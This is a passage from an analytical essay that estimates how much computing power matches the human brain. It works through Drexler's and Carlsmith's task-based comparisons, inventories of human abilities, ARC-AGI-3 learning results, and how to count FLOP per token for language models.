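If v is 10%, the only difference from Drexler's image case is the factor of 100 for quality. Without that factor, the formula gives 1e10 / (0.01 × 0.1) = 1e13, which is Drexler's answer. With it, the 2017 machine equals one brain instead of 100. The rest of the difference comes from v. Drexler works from volumes and gives the visual cortex 10% to 20% of the brain, while Carlsmith's range of 1% to 10% is a fraction of the brain's neurons. Moravec and Sandberg differed on the same choice, which can change the result here tenfold.

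Carlsmith's other guesses for q and s widen the range to 1e13 to 3e17 FLOP/s, a factor of 30,000, even though everyone can agree on how much computing power the classifier uses. He takes the result as only weak evidence that his main range is not far too low.

### A larger classifier and a language model

A 2022 forum post, *Estimating Brain-Equivalent Compute from Image Recognition Algorithms*, repeats the exercise with CoAtNet-7, a much larger classifier that takes 2.6e12 FLOP per picture. The post compares it with V1, the first area of the cortex to process signals from the eyes. V1 has about 280 million of the brain's 86 billion neurons, or 0.3%. At ten pictures a second, the calculation is:

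2.6e12 × 10 × (86e9 / 280e6) ≈ 8e15 FLOP/s

By volume, V1 is about 1% of the brain, and scaling by volume instead would give 2.6e15.

The author chose V1 alone to be conservative and to leave out processes that the program doesn't perform. But V1 only begins visual processing, and recognising an object also takes later areas. Matching the whole program to V1 therefore makes the brain share too small and the total too large. If the program did the work of the entire visual cortex, and that were 10% of the brain, the result would be 2.6e14.

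The image classifier CoAtNet-7 uses about 2,600 times as much computation per picture as EfficientNet-B2, another classifier. A researcher could use either one's figure in the formula as the computation needed to recognise images. Some of the extra computation improves accuracy, but nobody knows how much of it is needed to match human accuracy. The choice of program can therefore affect the estimate as much as the choice of brain share.

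*Estimating Brain-Equivalent Compute from Image Recognition Algorithms* collects the numbers, then concludes that its starting assumption, that a program already does what a brain region does, "doesn't hold up". CoAtNet-7 labels still pictures of 512 by 512 pixels, about a quarter of a million pixels, whereas the eye has about 120 million rods, the cells that detect dim light. The visual system also assembles a scene from the blurred fragments it receives as the eyes jump, builds something like a three-dimensional model, and follows changes over time. The paper also considers hearing, but the numbers were harder to get, and it judges that speech recognition still fell short of people, who can follow one voice in a crowded room. Drexler had treated a 2015 speech system as roughly human-level.

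One can make the same calculation for language. GPT-3 has nearly 2e11 learned numbers and uses about two FLOP for each of them, or 4e11 FLOP in total, to process a token (a word or part of a word). At three tokens a second, it would need about 1e12 FLOP/s. If the language areas are a tenth of the cortex, the whole cortex would need about 1e13 FLOP/s, close to Drexler's answer from translation.

This calculation works only if GPT-3 does everything the language areas do. That assumption already fixes how much computation human-level language takes, which the calculation is supposed to establish. The same objection applies to estimates of the brain's memory that assume a language model holds everything the language areas store. Drexler avoids this circularity by assigning a share of the brain only to the narrow task his system performs, but nobody knows how to measure that share.

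### Does a brain region do one job?

All of these estimates are easier to believe if each brain region has one main job, because the region's size then shows how much of the brain that job takes. Carlsmith reports that neuroscientists traditionally thought of the brain this way, but several of the experts he spoke to considered the view inaccurate, and one of them, Konrad Kording, said it was dying out.

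V1, the primary visual cortex, carries much more than visual signals, even though it should be one of the best cases for specialisation. In a 2018 experiment that Carlsmith cites, Stringer and colleagues showed pictures to mice while they moved spontaneously. The movements predicted activity in V1, and the neurons that responded to them overlapped with those that responded to the pictures. In 2017 Saleem and colleagues had mice run along a virtual corridor with identical landmarks in two places. A purely visual neuron should have responded the same way to both, but responses in V1 depended on where the mouse thought it was.

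Recordings from monkeys suggest the same thing. Carlsmith reports that Cadena and colleagues recorded from 307 neurons in V1 while showing the animals images. The image explained more than 15% of the variation in firing in only about half of these neurons, and about 28% on average in that half. Some of the remaining variation is probably noise, so these percentages are not shares of the brain, but they are low enough that V1 could be doing a lot of other work.

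If only part of V1's capacity goes to images, the task uses a smaller share of the brain and the estimate for the whole brain rises. If image processing took only a third of V1, for example, the forum estimate would rise from 8e15 to 2.4e16 FLOP/s. There may be no definite fraction. When the same neurons carry information about a picture and a movement at once, one cannot split them into visual and motor parts by counting cells.

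There is also evidence that image networks do something similar to what parts of the visual cortex do. Networks trained only to label pictures predict well, by the standards of the field, how neurons in these areas respond. Carlsmith cites one that accounted for 51.6% of the explainable variation in responses in monkey V1. In 2014 Yamins and colleagues got similar results for V4 and the inferior temporal cortex, two areas involved in later stages of vision. Researchers have also used such a network to design images that made V4 neurons fire more than they naturally do.

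These results make the comparison between network and cortex more reasonable, but they don't show what share of the brain the network is equivalent to. Two systems can detect the same features even if one of them also does much more. A correlation can also come from something trivial. Kording points out that one could describe half the variation in a computer's transistors without understanding what the computer does.

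### Were the systems as good as people?

In the usual test of image recognition, a program gives five guesses for each picture and gets credit if one of them is right. Carlsmith cites a test in which a person succeeded on 94.9% of pictures. GoogLeNet, the first Inception network, succeeded on 93.2% of the same sample, so Drexler was right to call the system's performance on this test comparable to a human's.

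The comparison looks worse on other pictures. ObjectNet is a set of photographs designed to remove regularities that programs can exploit, such as objects appearing against their usual backgrounds. In 2019 Barbu and colleagues found that programs did 40% to 45% worse on it than on other tests. The next year, as Carlsmith reports, Kolesnikov and colleagues improved the best result by 25% and reached 80% accuracy with five guesses. Much of the gap therefore came from weaknesses in particular programs, but it still shows that a human-level score on one test didn't mean human-level vision.

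Small changes to a picture could also make these programs badly wrong, and people may not be vulnerable in the same way. But when Geirhos and colleagues showed pictures for only 200 milliseconds, networks beat people by more than 5% on images like the ones the networks had trained on.

The task, naming the main object in a picture, was also narrow. Kate Storrs, a vision researcher who spoke to Carlsmith, described it as a tiny portion of what the visual system can do. People recognise about 5,000 faces on average and, by one estimate, can tell apart 30,000 kinds of object. They also see a space they can move through and things in it they can use.

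An estimate can allow for a program's narrower task in two ways, but it should not use both for the same shortfall. It can pair the computing power the program uses with a small share of the brain, as Drexler does, or it can estimate the computing power a program would need for the human version of the task and pair that with a larger share. Combining the narrow program's computing power with the brain share of the full human ability would greatly underestimate the computing power needed to match the brain.

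### How the old results compare with current systems

Drexler's three systems date from 2014 to 2016, and CoAtNet-7 from 2021, so these comparisons are out of date. Current general-purpose models can answer questions about a photograph or hold a spoken conversation. These abilities cover much more of what people do with sight and hearing than choosing one of 1,000 labels or transcribing speech. They also take far more computation than the 1e9 to 1e11 FLOP/s in Drexler's table.

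Updating Drexler's answer requires new estimates of both the computing power the program uses and the share of the brain its task would occupy. A current model uses a larger fraction of a 1e15 FLOP/s machine, which lowers R, but it also does work that would occupy a larger share of a brain, which raises R, so R could rise or fall overall. Newer systems make the comparison less artificial because their task is closer to the human one, but someone still has to guess the brain share.

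### How much does the agreement count for?

Drexler gives considerable weight to the similar answers he got from different tasks. But his three brain shares are one person's rounded guesses, so their agreement is less impressive than agreement between independent measurements would be. The same mistake could affect all three. If he generally overestimated how much brain activity a narrow task needs, all three comparisons would make the machine look too powerful.

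The choice of tasks may bias the comparison in the same direction. Drexler could use only tasks that AI systems already did well by 2016. Engineers probably succeed first at tasks that need little computation compared with what the brain uses for them. If so, the tasks available to him made the brain look easier to match than a fair sample of human abilities would have. Reviewing a scientific paper might have given a very different R, but no system could do it well enough for anyone to measure the computation required.

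By Drexler's figures, the three tasks together take up 1.2% of the brain and require about 1.1e11 FLOP/s. Dividing the second figure by the first gives roughly 1e13 FLOP/s for the whole brain. About 99% of that total is for work for which he made no FLOP/s estimate, on the assumption that it needs as many FLOP/s per unit of brain activity as transcribing, labelling and translating do.

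## Can everything a person can do be put on a list?

Drexler had estimates of the computing power needed for three tasks and used them to represent the rest of the brain. Adding up computing power task by task would require a figure for everything a person does, and therefore a complete list of those tasks. Nobody seems to have drawn up such a list for this purpose. The closest lists were made for other reasons, such as describing jobs, testing intelligence or judging how close AI systems have come to human ability.

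### Tasks, abilities and brain functions

These lists contain tasks, abilities and brain functions. Writing down every word of a one-minute recording within a minute, with no more than two mistakes, is a task. Auditory processing is an ability, which psychologists infer from a person's results on many hearing tests. Detecting edges in an image is a brain function, which brain tissue performs whether or not anyone sets it as a task. *AI Evaluation* (2014), a survey of how researchers test AI systems, describes tasks as measuring instruments and abilities as constructs.

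Researchers can measure computation directly only for tasks. An ability has no inputs and outputs of its own, so anyone estimating the computation it requires must first choose tasks to represent it, and that choice can determine the estimate. For example, the image classifiers EfficientNet-B2 and CoAtNet-7 could each represent "visual processing", but the computation they need differs about 2,600-fold. One can also estimate the computation for a brain function, as Moravec did for the retina, but a list that mixes brain functions with tasks may count the same work twice. Recognising a face includes finding its edges, so a list with both entries would count edge-finding twice.

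### What the existing lists contain

The US Department of Labor sponsors O*NET, an online database that describes about 900 occupations for job seekers, employers and careers advisers. It holds roughly 19,000 short descriptions of tasks people do at work. It also rates occupations on 52 abilities: 21 cognitive ones such as memorization, 10 psychomotor ones such as finger dexterity, 9 physical ones such as trunk strength and 12 sensory ones such as night vision. It therefore covers bodily abilities much more fully than the lists AI researchers use.

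O*NET describes paid work, so it leaves out most of the rest of life, such as bringing up one's own children or keeping up a friendship. It also leaves out much of what all jobs have in common. For example, one entry for nurses is that they record patients' medical information and vital signs. That also requires walking to the bedside and understanding a patient who mumbles, but the entry doesn't mention either. The entry is close to being a task, but a programmer could not estimate the computing power it requires, because it doesn't specify what information the nurse starts with, how long the job may take or how many errors are acceptable. Somebody would have to write those conditions for each of the 19,000 statements.

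Psychologists who study intelligence have a different sort of list, the Cattell-Horn-Carroll scheme, which arranges human abilities in layers. *A minimal dynamical model of human-AI cognitive coevolution* (2026) describes Kevin McGrew's version, which has general intelligence at the top, 16 broad abilities below it and more than 80 narrow abilities at the bottom. The broad abilities include reasoning about new problems, short-term memory, reaction time, smell, touch and the control of movement.

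The scheme comes from factor analysis. Researchers give many tests to many people, look for groups of tests on which the same people tend to do well, and treat each group as evidence of an underlying ability. This method can only find abilities in which people differ. If every healthy adult can tell a cup from a saucer, a test of that skill gives everyone the same score, and those scores can't correlate with scores on other tests. The scheme is therefore likely to miss things that everybody does easily. This is a problem for estimating computing power, because something easy for everyone may still take a great deal of computation.

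Hendrycks, Song and colleagues (2025), in *A Definition of AGI*, adapted the scheme to test AI systems. AGI stands for artificial general intelligence, which they define as AI that matches a well-educated adult in the range and quality of their thinking. They break this down into ten abilities, each worth 10% of the total score. GPT-4, released in 2023, scored 27% and GPT-5, released in 2025, scored 57%:

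| Ability | GPT-4 | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 8% | 9% |
| Reading and writing | 6% | 10% |
| Mathematics | 4% | 10% |
| On-the-spot reasoning | 0% | 7% |
| Working memory | 2% | 4% |
| Storing long-term memories | 0% | 0% |
| Retrieving long-term memories | 4% | 4% |
| Vision | 0% | 4% |
| Hearing | 0% | 6% |
| Speed | 3% | 3% |

Some of the entries come with sample questions, such as whether making a sandwich takes longer than baking bread, and one could count the FLOP a model uses to answer them. Hendrycks and colleagues weighted the entries equally to reward breadth, so the weights don't show how much computing power each one needs. There is no reason to think that arithmetic needs as many FLOP/s as following a film. Speed doesn't need a separate estimate, because every task being estimated already needs a time limit.

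They left out movement and touch because they wanted to measure the mind, not the quality of its sensors and motors. By the count in *A minimal dynamical model of human-AI cognitive coevolution*, this removed six of McGrew's 16 broad abilities. They also left out the specialist knowledge of particular jobs. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026), which compares definitions of AGI, counts it as a strength that psychologists had fixed the list's structure in advance, so nobody can pass by picking the abilities at which their system excels. But it adds that this definition requires a system only to cover many areas, not to cope with new conditions.

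*Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues, 2026), from Google DeepMind, gives the fullest of the recent lists. It divides human cognition into ten faculties. Eight are building blocks: perception, generation (producing speech, text or movement), attention, learning, memory, reasoning, metacognition (monitoring one's own thinking) and executive functions such as planning. The other two, problem solving and social cognition, combine several of the eight. An appendix divides the faculties into much smaller abilities, such as telling speakers apart by voice or remembering to buy milk on reaching the shop.

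The list is more detailed in some areas than others. Visual perception has 13 entries, from detecting brightness to understanding a video, while motor control has one, which covers everything from threading a needle to playing football. Burnell and colleagues say touch, smell and the sense of temperature could be useful for cooking or manufacturing, but leave them out of the detailed list because it is unclear how much they matter for intelligence. They present the list as a practical starting point, not a definitive account.

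Burnell and colleagues list abilities rather than tasks, but their proposed tests would supply much of what an estimate of computing power needs. They want to test each ability with several tasks and compare the results with those of a representative sample of adults who have finished secondary school, working under the same conditions. An estimate could use the sample's median score as its standard of quality. They decided not to make speed one of their ten faculties, partly because it depends on hardware, and recommend measuring it on every task. A few abilities would still be impossible to estimate this way. One is generating thoughts, which they acknowledge may be impossible to evaluate because thoughts are internal. Without an output to check, nobody can tell whether a program has done the task.

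These lists also differ in whose abilities they describe. O*NET covers the work of a whole economy, and nobody can do all 900 jobs. The lists from Hendrycks and colleagues and from Burnell and colleagues describe something closer to one educated adult. A figure for "a person" should use the second kind of list, but that kind covers only what a typical adult can do today and leaves out what they might have learned to do, such as surgery.

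### The long tail

Combining all four lists would fill many of the gaps, but it would still miss a very large number of tasks that each come up too rarely for anyone to write down. Few people will ever have to get a bat out of a bedroom or work out from a smell which appliance is overheating. But there are so many such tasks that most people probably face one fairly often.

Other tasks are common but not written down. People stand at a suitable distance from each other when they talk, and can tell a pause for thought from an invitation to speak. Since they do these things without instructions, job descriptions leave them out, and intelligence tests mostly do too.

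Combinations are the largest group. With 80 narrow abilities there are 3,160 possible pairs and 82,160 possible sets of three, not counting the different materials and places people apply them to. Making tea in a stranger's kitchen takes planning, guessing where the cups are kept, recognizing an unfamiliar kettle, and controlling the hands. Each of these has some entry on DeepMind's list, but a machine could pass a separate test of each and still fail to make the tea. Burnell and colleagues added their two composite faculties because separate tests miss this, and they warn that testing abilities is no substitute for trying a system on the whole job. Whether a combination also needs more computing power than its parts is a question about how to add the estimates.

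One can at least estimate how incomplete a list is. Alan Turing and the statistician I. J. Good devised a method for a similar problem during their wartime codebreaking:

chance that the next observation is new ≈ (number of kinds seen exactly once) ÷ (total number of observations)

Suppose observers recorded 10,000 things that people did, sorted them into tasks, and found 800 tasks that came up only once. The chance that the next thing they recorded would not be on their list would be about 8%. This figure depends on how finely they divide tasks, because if they count using each make of kettle as a separate task, they will keep finding new ones. It also doesn't measure how much computing power the missing tasks need. A rare task adds little to the estimate if it uses the same sight, memory and planning as common tasks, but a lot if it needs something that no listed task needs.

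### Tasks that are on no list yet

A more serious objection than the long tail is that even a complete list of what people do today would leave out what they could learn to do later. People learn new software, games and jobs, some of which did not exist when they were born. A machine that could do every task on the list but could not learn others would fall behind a person as soon as new tasks appeared.

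François Chollet, an AI researcher, built a definition of intelligence on this point in *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019). *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), a paper from the ARC Prize Foundation, which he co-founded, summarises the idea: general intelligence is efficiency in acquiring skills, as opposed to performance on particular tasks. Leaving out some details, his measure for a single task has this form:

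efficiency = (skill reached × difficulty of generalising) ÷ (prior knowledge + experience)

The difficulty of generalising is how far the task differs from what the system has already encountered. The full measure is an average over a range of tasks. A program that becomes a chess grandmaster through millions of practice games may have far more skill than a child who learned the rules this afternoon and can already play a sensible game. The child may still score higher on Chollet's measure, because the child needed so little experience to gain that skill.

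If he is right, a list of tasks measures the results of intelligence but not intelligence itself. Two systems could do the same tasks today, at the same running cost, and differ enormously in what they could do next year. But his measure doesn't yield a figure for computing power either, because computation isn't part of the formula. A system could learn from as few examples as a person while using a thousand times as many FLOP/s.

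### Can learning be an entry?

One reply is to put learning on the list. Burnell and colleagues list several kinds: forming concepts, associating things that occur together, learning from reward and punishment, watching others, practising a skill and learning a language. Hendrycks and colleagues include storing new long-term memories. If a machine can learn as people do, the list doesn't need an entry for every task a person might learn.

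"Learning" is an ability, though, so it needs a specification before anyone can estimate the computing power it requires. A usable one might be to take any unfamiliar board game and its rules, and play as well as an average beginner after ten practice games and two hours. The limit on practice is essential because without it, a program could count as learning Go the way a person does even if it needed far more games. Carlsmith mentions that DeepMind's AlphaGo Zero trained on about 5 million games of Go. Someone who played five games a day for 50 years would play about 91,000, less than a fiftieth as many.

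The next problem is which computation to count. Today's language models can learn something new in two main ways. In the first, called in-context learning, the new information is part of the text the model is working on. The model's learned numbers stay fixed, and it does better because it can refer back to earlier examples, moves or notes. This takes only the computation needed to run the model, though a longer text usually requires more. In the second, developers train the model further, which changes its numbers. Burnell and colleagues observe that many current systems learn only in these two ways, and that a robust system would also have to keep learning over time and retain what it learned.

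For a learning task on the list, the estimate counts all computation after someone sets the task. It excludes training that finished beforehand, which was part of creating the system, just as it excludes a person's childhood and evolutionary history. If a system can learn the new game only through another training run, that run must fit within the task's time limit, and the estimate includes its FLOP.

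Carlsmith's approach is consistent with this rule. He treats learning as part of what the brain does from moment to moment, so he includes it in the FLOP/s needed to run a model of the brain. Several of his experts preferred a comparison with neural networks which suggests that including learning roughly doubles that figure. If so, it makes little difference to an estimate whose plausible range spans a factor of 10,000.

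One gets a very different answer by costing a real training run. To the nearest power of ten, GPT-3 took 1e23 FLOP to train, but a closer figure is 3e23. If a person takes 20 years, or about 6.3e8 seconds, to reach an adult command of language, a machine that did the same training in that time would need:

3e23 ÷ 6.3e8 ≈ 4.8e14 FLOP/s

Running GPT-3 at three tokens a second takes about 1e12 FLOP/s, and doubling that to account for learning gives 2e12 FLOP/s. The two ways of estimating the compute needed for learning differ by a factor of about 240.

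The difference comes from data. GPT-3 trained on roughly 300 billion tokens, while someone who took in three tokens a second nonstop for 20 years would reach about 2 billion. Doubling the computing power needed to run the network would be enough to train it on the words a person meets, at the usual amount of computation per word, but a network trained that way on so few words would not learn as much as a person does. The computation in GPT-3's training run covers what GPT-3 learned, but the run used far more experience than people need. The list requires the amount of computation needed to learn as much as a person from as little experience, which can be measured only with a system that learns that way.

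### ARC-AGI-3

Such systems now exist for one narrow kind of learning. ARC-AGI-3, which the ARC Prize Foundation released in March 2026, is a set of 135 small computer games that test how quickly a player can learn something new. Each game appears on a grid of 64 by 64 cells in up to 16 colours. The player has up to five keys, an undo action and the option of selecting a cell. The player gets no instructions and isn't told the goal, so they have to work out the rules and how to win by trying things. Each game's first level is easy, and later levels combine rules from earlier ones.

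The designers tried to make prior knowledge useless, apart from basic ideas that nearly all people share: that objects persist, that shapes can be symmetrical or inside one another, that things fall and bounce, and that some things act with a purpose. The games contain no words, numbers or familiar symbols. They advance only when the player acts, so quick reactions don't help.

Scores depend on the number of actions that change the game. For each level:

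level score = (human actions ÷ system's actions)²

A system that takes ten times as many actions as the human baseline gets 1% for the level, and one that takes twice as many gets 25%. An unfinished level scores zero. A cap limits the credit for beating the human baseline, and later levels count more. Thinking between moves doesn't lower the score, so the score, like Chollet's definition, accounts for how much experience a system needs but not how much computation it uses.

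The foundation tested 486 members of the public on 414 candidate games. Ten people tried each game, and the median attempt lasted 7.4 minutes. The foundation reports that people can solve 100% of the games, which means at least two of the ten finished every level of each game it kept. A typical person wouldn't necessarily score 100%. The human baseline for a level is roughly the median number of actions among the people who completed it, so those who gave up don't lower the standard. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) estimates from the foundation's records that the average tester scored 48% on the public games.

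At first, AI systems could hardly play. The Decoder's *ARC-AGI-3 offers $2M to any AI that matches untrained humans* reported a best score of 0.37% at the launch, for Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview, measured against the second-best of the ten human players. The April version of *ARC-AGI-3*, which uses the median player as its standard, puts Claude Opus 4.6 first at 0.50%. GPT-5.5 later scored only 0.43%, in a run that cost about $10,000, according to The Decoder's *Even the latest AI models make three systematic reasoning errors*. Within six months of the launch, the best score was close to 100%.

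Scores depended heavily on how much a system could remember between moves. In the foundation's standard set-up, a model can carry forward notes it chooses to write, but it loses its private reasoning after every move. OpenAI found that GPT-5.6 Sol had to work out the game afresh each time. When OpenAI let the model keep its reasoning, and summarised old material instead of deleting it, the score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and the model produced only a sixth as much output. Chollet accepted this kind of change. The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3* quotes him as ruling out set-ups made for the test but allowing general settings that every customer can use. The foundation now publishes results for both its standard set-up and one that uses the developer's own memory features.

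ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives the highest official results, from September 2026. In this table, "semi-private" games are ones that the foundation doesn't publish but uses to test commercial models:

| System | Games | What it keeps between moves | Score | Cost of run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 (March 2026) | Semi-private | Its notes | 0.50% | – |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Semi-private | Its notes | 7.8% | – |
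| Claude Opus 5 (July 2026) | Semi-private | Its notes | 30.2% | – |
| GPT-6 Astra (September 2026) | Semi-private | Its notes | 62.7% | $26,098 |
| GPT-6 Astra (September 2026) | Semi-private | Private reasoning and summaries | 99.9% | $18,817 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Public | Its notes | 13.3% | – |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Public | Private reasoning and summaries | 38.3% | – |

Systems built specially for the games are a separate category. *Transforming Integer Grids to Spatial Intuition* (2026) describes one that scored 63.5% on the public games. Such results may reflect the designer's understanding as much as the model's. When researchers at Duke University wrote supporting software for Claude Opus 4.6, the model's score rose from 0% to 97.1% on one game but stayed at 0% on another that they had not seen when they wrote the software.

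### How much learning do the games test?

Astra's result is good evidence that a machine can learn some new tasks from as little experience as a person, so the March scores can no longer be cited as proof that AI cannot learn new tasks. With its memory features and its highest reasoning setting, Astra needed fewer actions than the human baseline on 96% of levels. It worked out rules, wrote them down in a compact notation of its own and planned with them. The foundation found that once a leading model understands how a game works, it generally plays about as efficiently as people do. The foundation had expected people to remain more efficient even after machines could finish the games.

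It is less clear how new the games were to the models. *ARC-AGI-3* argues that developers, perhaps unintentionally, had trained their models on huge numbers of puzzles like those in the two earlier ARC tests. As evidence, it reports that Gemini 3 used the puzzles' colour code without being given it. Developers could do the same with games. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Opus 5 blows past Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol* cites results from Witness, a private set of puzzle games by Guanghan Ning. Claude Opus 5 improved much less over its predecessor on Witness than on ARC-AGI-3, and it did worse than its predecessor on a game that combined rules in an unfamiliar way. Ning thinks this fits training on similar games, though his test can't show what data Anthropic used. Astra came out about six months after the public games, so it may also have been trained on similar ones.

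The estimate of computing power depends on whether a model learns during training or during the task. If the model met thousands of similar games in training, it did much of the learning before anyone set the task. Running it on the task would then appear to take little computing power, because training had already used the rest. People bring a lifetime of experience to the games too, so prior learning isn't cheating. But we can't use the computing power needed to learn a familiar type of game as an estimate for learning in general.

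The games also cover only a small part of what people learn. ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* claims that they make the same demands as real-world tasks: novelty, ambiguity, planning and adaptation. But its later analysis of Astra says that the games' fixed rules and definite goals don't represent the complexity of the real world. A game takes minutes, and the test doesn't check whether the player remembers it a month later. Learning to ride a bicycle involves the body and learning a trade takes years, so neither resembles the games much. The models also receive each picture as text, so they don't have to interpret an image. An estimate could therefore list "learn an unfamiliar grid game within 20 minutes" as one entry, but it would need others for motor skills, languages and knowledge that builds up over years.

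The published costs don't give a figure in FLOP/s even for this one entry. The semi-private set has 55 games, so if Astra's $18,817 covers all of them once, each game cost about $340. The foundation paid people about $13 per game tried, plus $5 per game solved. It calculates that the electricity to power a brain for one game would cost less than a tenth of a cent. None of these figures measures computation, because OpenAI's price includes its hardware and any profit, and a tester's fee pays mostly for time. Astra's price also varied with the reasoning setting. In the standard set-up, its run cost $49,791 with reasoning switched off and $26,098 with reasoning at the maximum, and the cheaper run scored far higher.

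## How is the computing cost of a mental task worked out?

The prices that companies charge to play ARC-AGI-3 don't reveal how much arithmetic their models perform. When a model's design is public, though, anyone can work out the arithmetic for a mental task in four steps:

1. Specify the task's inputs, outputs and standard of quality, and how long a person takes.
2. Find a system that meets the specification, and check it against people who work under the same conditions.
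3. Count the FLOP that the system performs between receiving the task and finishing it.
4. Divide by the time a person takes.

c = F ÷ t

In this formula, F is the number of FLOP, t is the person's time in seconds, and c is the computing power in FLOP/s. The machine's own time doesn't affect c. If a model needs six minutes for a job that takes a person an hour, a computer a tenth as powerful would keep pace with the person. The choice of person does affect c. Matching an expert who takes 20 minutes requires six times as many FLOP/s as matching a beginner who takes two hours.

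### Two FLOP per parameter

A language model handles text as tokens, and an English word is about 1.3 tokens on average. It turns each token into a list of numbers and passes the list through a series of layers. Most of a layer's work has this form:

yⱼ = Σ wⱼᵢ × xᵢ

Here x is the list that enters the layer, y is the list that leaves it, and the w's are parameters, the numbers the model learned in training. Each parameter requires one multiplication and one addition, or two FLOP. A model that uses N parameters for a token therefore performs about 2 × N FLOP to read or write it. This estimate leaves out some minor operations, such as rescaling the lists between layers.

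N counts only active parameters, the ones the model uses for that token. Mistral Large 4, which the French company Mistral released in October 2026, stores about a trillion parameters but leaves most of them idle at any moment. It contains 128 small networks, called experts, and for each token it uses four of them plus one that is always on. According to news.at's *Mistral Large 4*, Mistral's documentation puts the active parameters at about 52 billion. Gerke, in *Large 4*, had reported about 49 billion when the preview came out, a difference of only 6%. With 52 billion, each token takes:

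2 × 5.2e10 ≈ 1e11 FLOP

Using the full trillion would give 2e12, about 20 times too many.

Long texts add a second term. In a step called attention, each layer compares the new token with every earlier token, then collects information from the ones that seem relevant. If the lists are d numbers long, the comparison takes about 2 × d FLOP per earlier token and the collection takes another 2 × d. For a model with L layers and n earlier tokens, the total is:

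FLOP per token ≈ 2 × N + 4 × L × d × n

GPT-3 has 175 billion parameters and 96 layers, and its lists are 12,288 numbers long. The first term is 3.5e11 FLOP. The second is about 4.7e6 FLOP for each earlier token, so with 2,048 earlier tokens, the most GPT-3 could handle, attention adds only 3%. If a model of the same design could handle longer texts, the second term would exceed the first at about 74,000 tokens. Many newer models reduce the computation attention needs, for example by comparing each token with only some of the earlier ones.

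### A conversation

People speak at about 150 words a minute, or roughly three tokens a second. For Mistral Large 4 to speak at that rate takes:

1e11 × 3 = 3e11 FLOP/s

Listening takes as much computing power as speaking, since reading a token requires as much arithmetic as writing one, and the two speakers take turns. By Drexler's figures, transcribing the speech would add only about 1e9 FLOP/s. Attention could add more. An hour of conversation is about 11,000 tokens, and with attention like GPT-3's, the last token would take about 50% more FLOP than the first.

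This is an average, and the peak can be far higher. People usually begin to answer within about a fifth of a second. If someone talks for 30 seconds and the model processes nothing until they stop, it has to process all 90 tokens in that fifth of a second, which takes about 5e13 FLOP/s. The model avoids this peak if it processes each word as it arrives.

Many recent models also write out their working in "reasoning tokens" before they answer. Suppose the model writes 500 of them before each reply and replies every 20 seconds. That adds 25 tokens a second to the original three and raises the average to about 3e12 FLOP/s. Generating all 500 in a one-second pause would require a peak of about 5e13 FLOP/s.

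All of these figures depend on the assumption that Mistral Large 4 talks as well as a person, which can't be established by counting tokens. According to news.at, all the published test results come from Mistral itself.

### A problem that takes an hour

A model might write 50,000 reasoning tokens before it answers a mathematics problem that takes a person an hour. Results on FrontierMath, a set of a few hundred very hard mathematics problems, suggest that this number is plausible. *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026), from Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks trends in AI, reports that one model wrote about 43 million tokens on the set and another wrote about 5 million for a similar score. That is between 10,000 and 200,000 tokens per problem.

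For Mistral Large 4, ignoring attention, the calculation is:

50,000 × 1.04e11 ÷ 3,600 ≈ 1.4e12 FLOP/s

The same model could write a 1,000-token answer with no reasoning using about 3e10 FLOP/s. Counting only the final answer would therefore underestimate the computing power the task needs by a factor of about 50. Developers of closed models, whose parameters are private, often hide the reasoning too, although they usually charge users for it.

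Attention matters more here because the text is longer. On average, each of the 50,000 tokens has 25,000 before it. If attention took as many FLOP per earlier token as GPT-3's does, it would roughly double the total, to about 3e12 FLOP/s.

### How often must it succeed?

A model that solves a problem once may fail the next time. *Can your AI agent be cheaper?* (2026) gives success rates for coding agents, which are models that edit and run software by themselves. On one task, an agent given the original description of a bug succeeded 47% of the time with little reasoning and 99% of the time with a high reasoning setting. Rewriting the description in a more structured form also raised success to nearly 100%, so part of the computation in the runs with the original description made up for unclear instructions.

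One can also let the model try again. If each attempt succeeds with probability p, independently of the others, the chance of at least one success in k attempts is:

1 − (1 − p)ᵏ

The standard is a person's success rate. If people solve the problem 85% of the time and each attempt has a probability p = 0.47 of success, three attempts are enough to match them. Getting above 99% would take eight.

The formula works only if someone can tell which attempt succeeded. A programmer can often find out by running tests, but for an essay, another model or a person has to choose the best version, and the estimate must include the computation used to choose. The attempts may also not be independent. A model that misunderstands a problem may misunderstand it every time, in which case more attempts don't help.

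Here is how these choices change the figure for the hour-long problem on Mistral Large 4:

| What the model does | FLOP | FLOP/s over an hour |
|---|---|---|
| Writes a 1,000-token answer with no reasoning | 1e14 | 3e10 |
| Writes 50,000 tokens once | 5e15 | 1.4e12 |
| Makes eight attempts of 50,000 tokens | 4e16 | 1.2e13 |
| Makes eight attempts, with attention like GPT-3's | 9e16 | 2.5e13 |

For the same model and problem, the highest figure is more than 800 times the lowest. An estimate for a reasoning task is therefore hard to interpret without the number of tokens, the number of attempts and the success rate.

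Estimates in money have the same weakness. Redwood Research, an AI safety group, calculates that running a leading model on a task costs roughly 3% of what a person would cost, at the task length where the model succeeds half the time. If someone can spot the failures and rerun those tasks, the average cost per success is about 6% of the human cost. Few employers would accept work with a 50% failure rate if the failures went unnoticed.

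### Why price is a poor substitute

The makers of most leading models don't publish the number of active parameters, so outsiders can't apply the rule of two FLOP per parameter. They can use price per token as a substitute, but price also depends on the maker's profit. If a closed model costs ten times as much per token as Mistral Large 4, it may do ten times as much arithmetic, or only about twice as much if its ratio of price to computing cost is five times as high.

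Even for one model, price isn't proportional to FLOP. Mistral charges $0.70 per million tokens that Large 4 reads and $2.10 per million that it writes, although each token takes about 1e11 FLOP either way. Writing is more expensive largely because it occupies the chips for longer. The model writes one token at a time and has to fetch its parameters from memory at every step, whereas it can read many tokens together.

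Coding agents make the mismatch larger. They work in many short steps, and at each step they refer back to everything so far. The provider stores intermediate results for text the model has already read, so the model doesn't have to process it again, except in attention. The table combines the shares in *Can your AI agent be cheaper?*, at the list prices of the Chinese model Kimi K3 and with little reasoning, with the rule of two FLOP per parameter:

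| Kind of token | Share of tokens | Share of FLOP, without attention | Share of spending |
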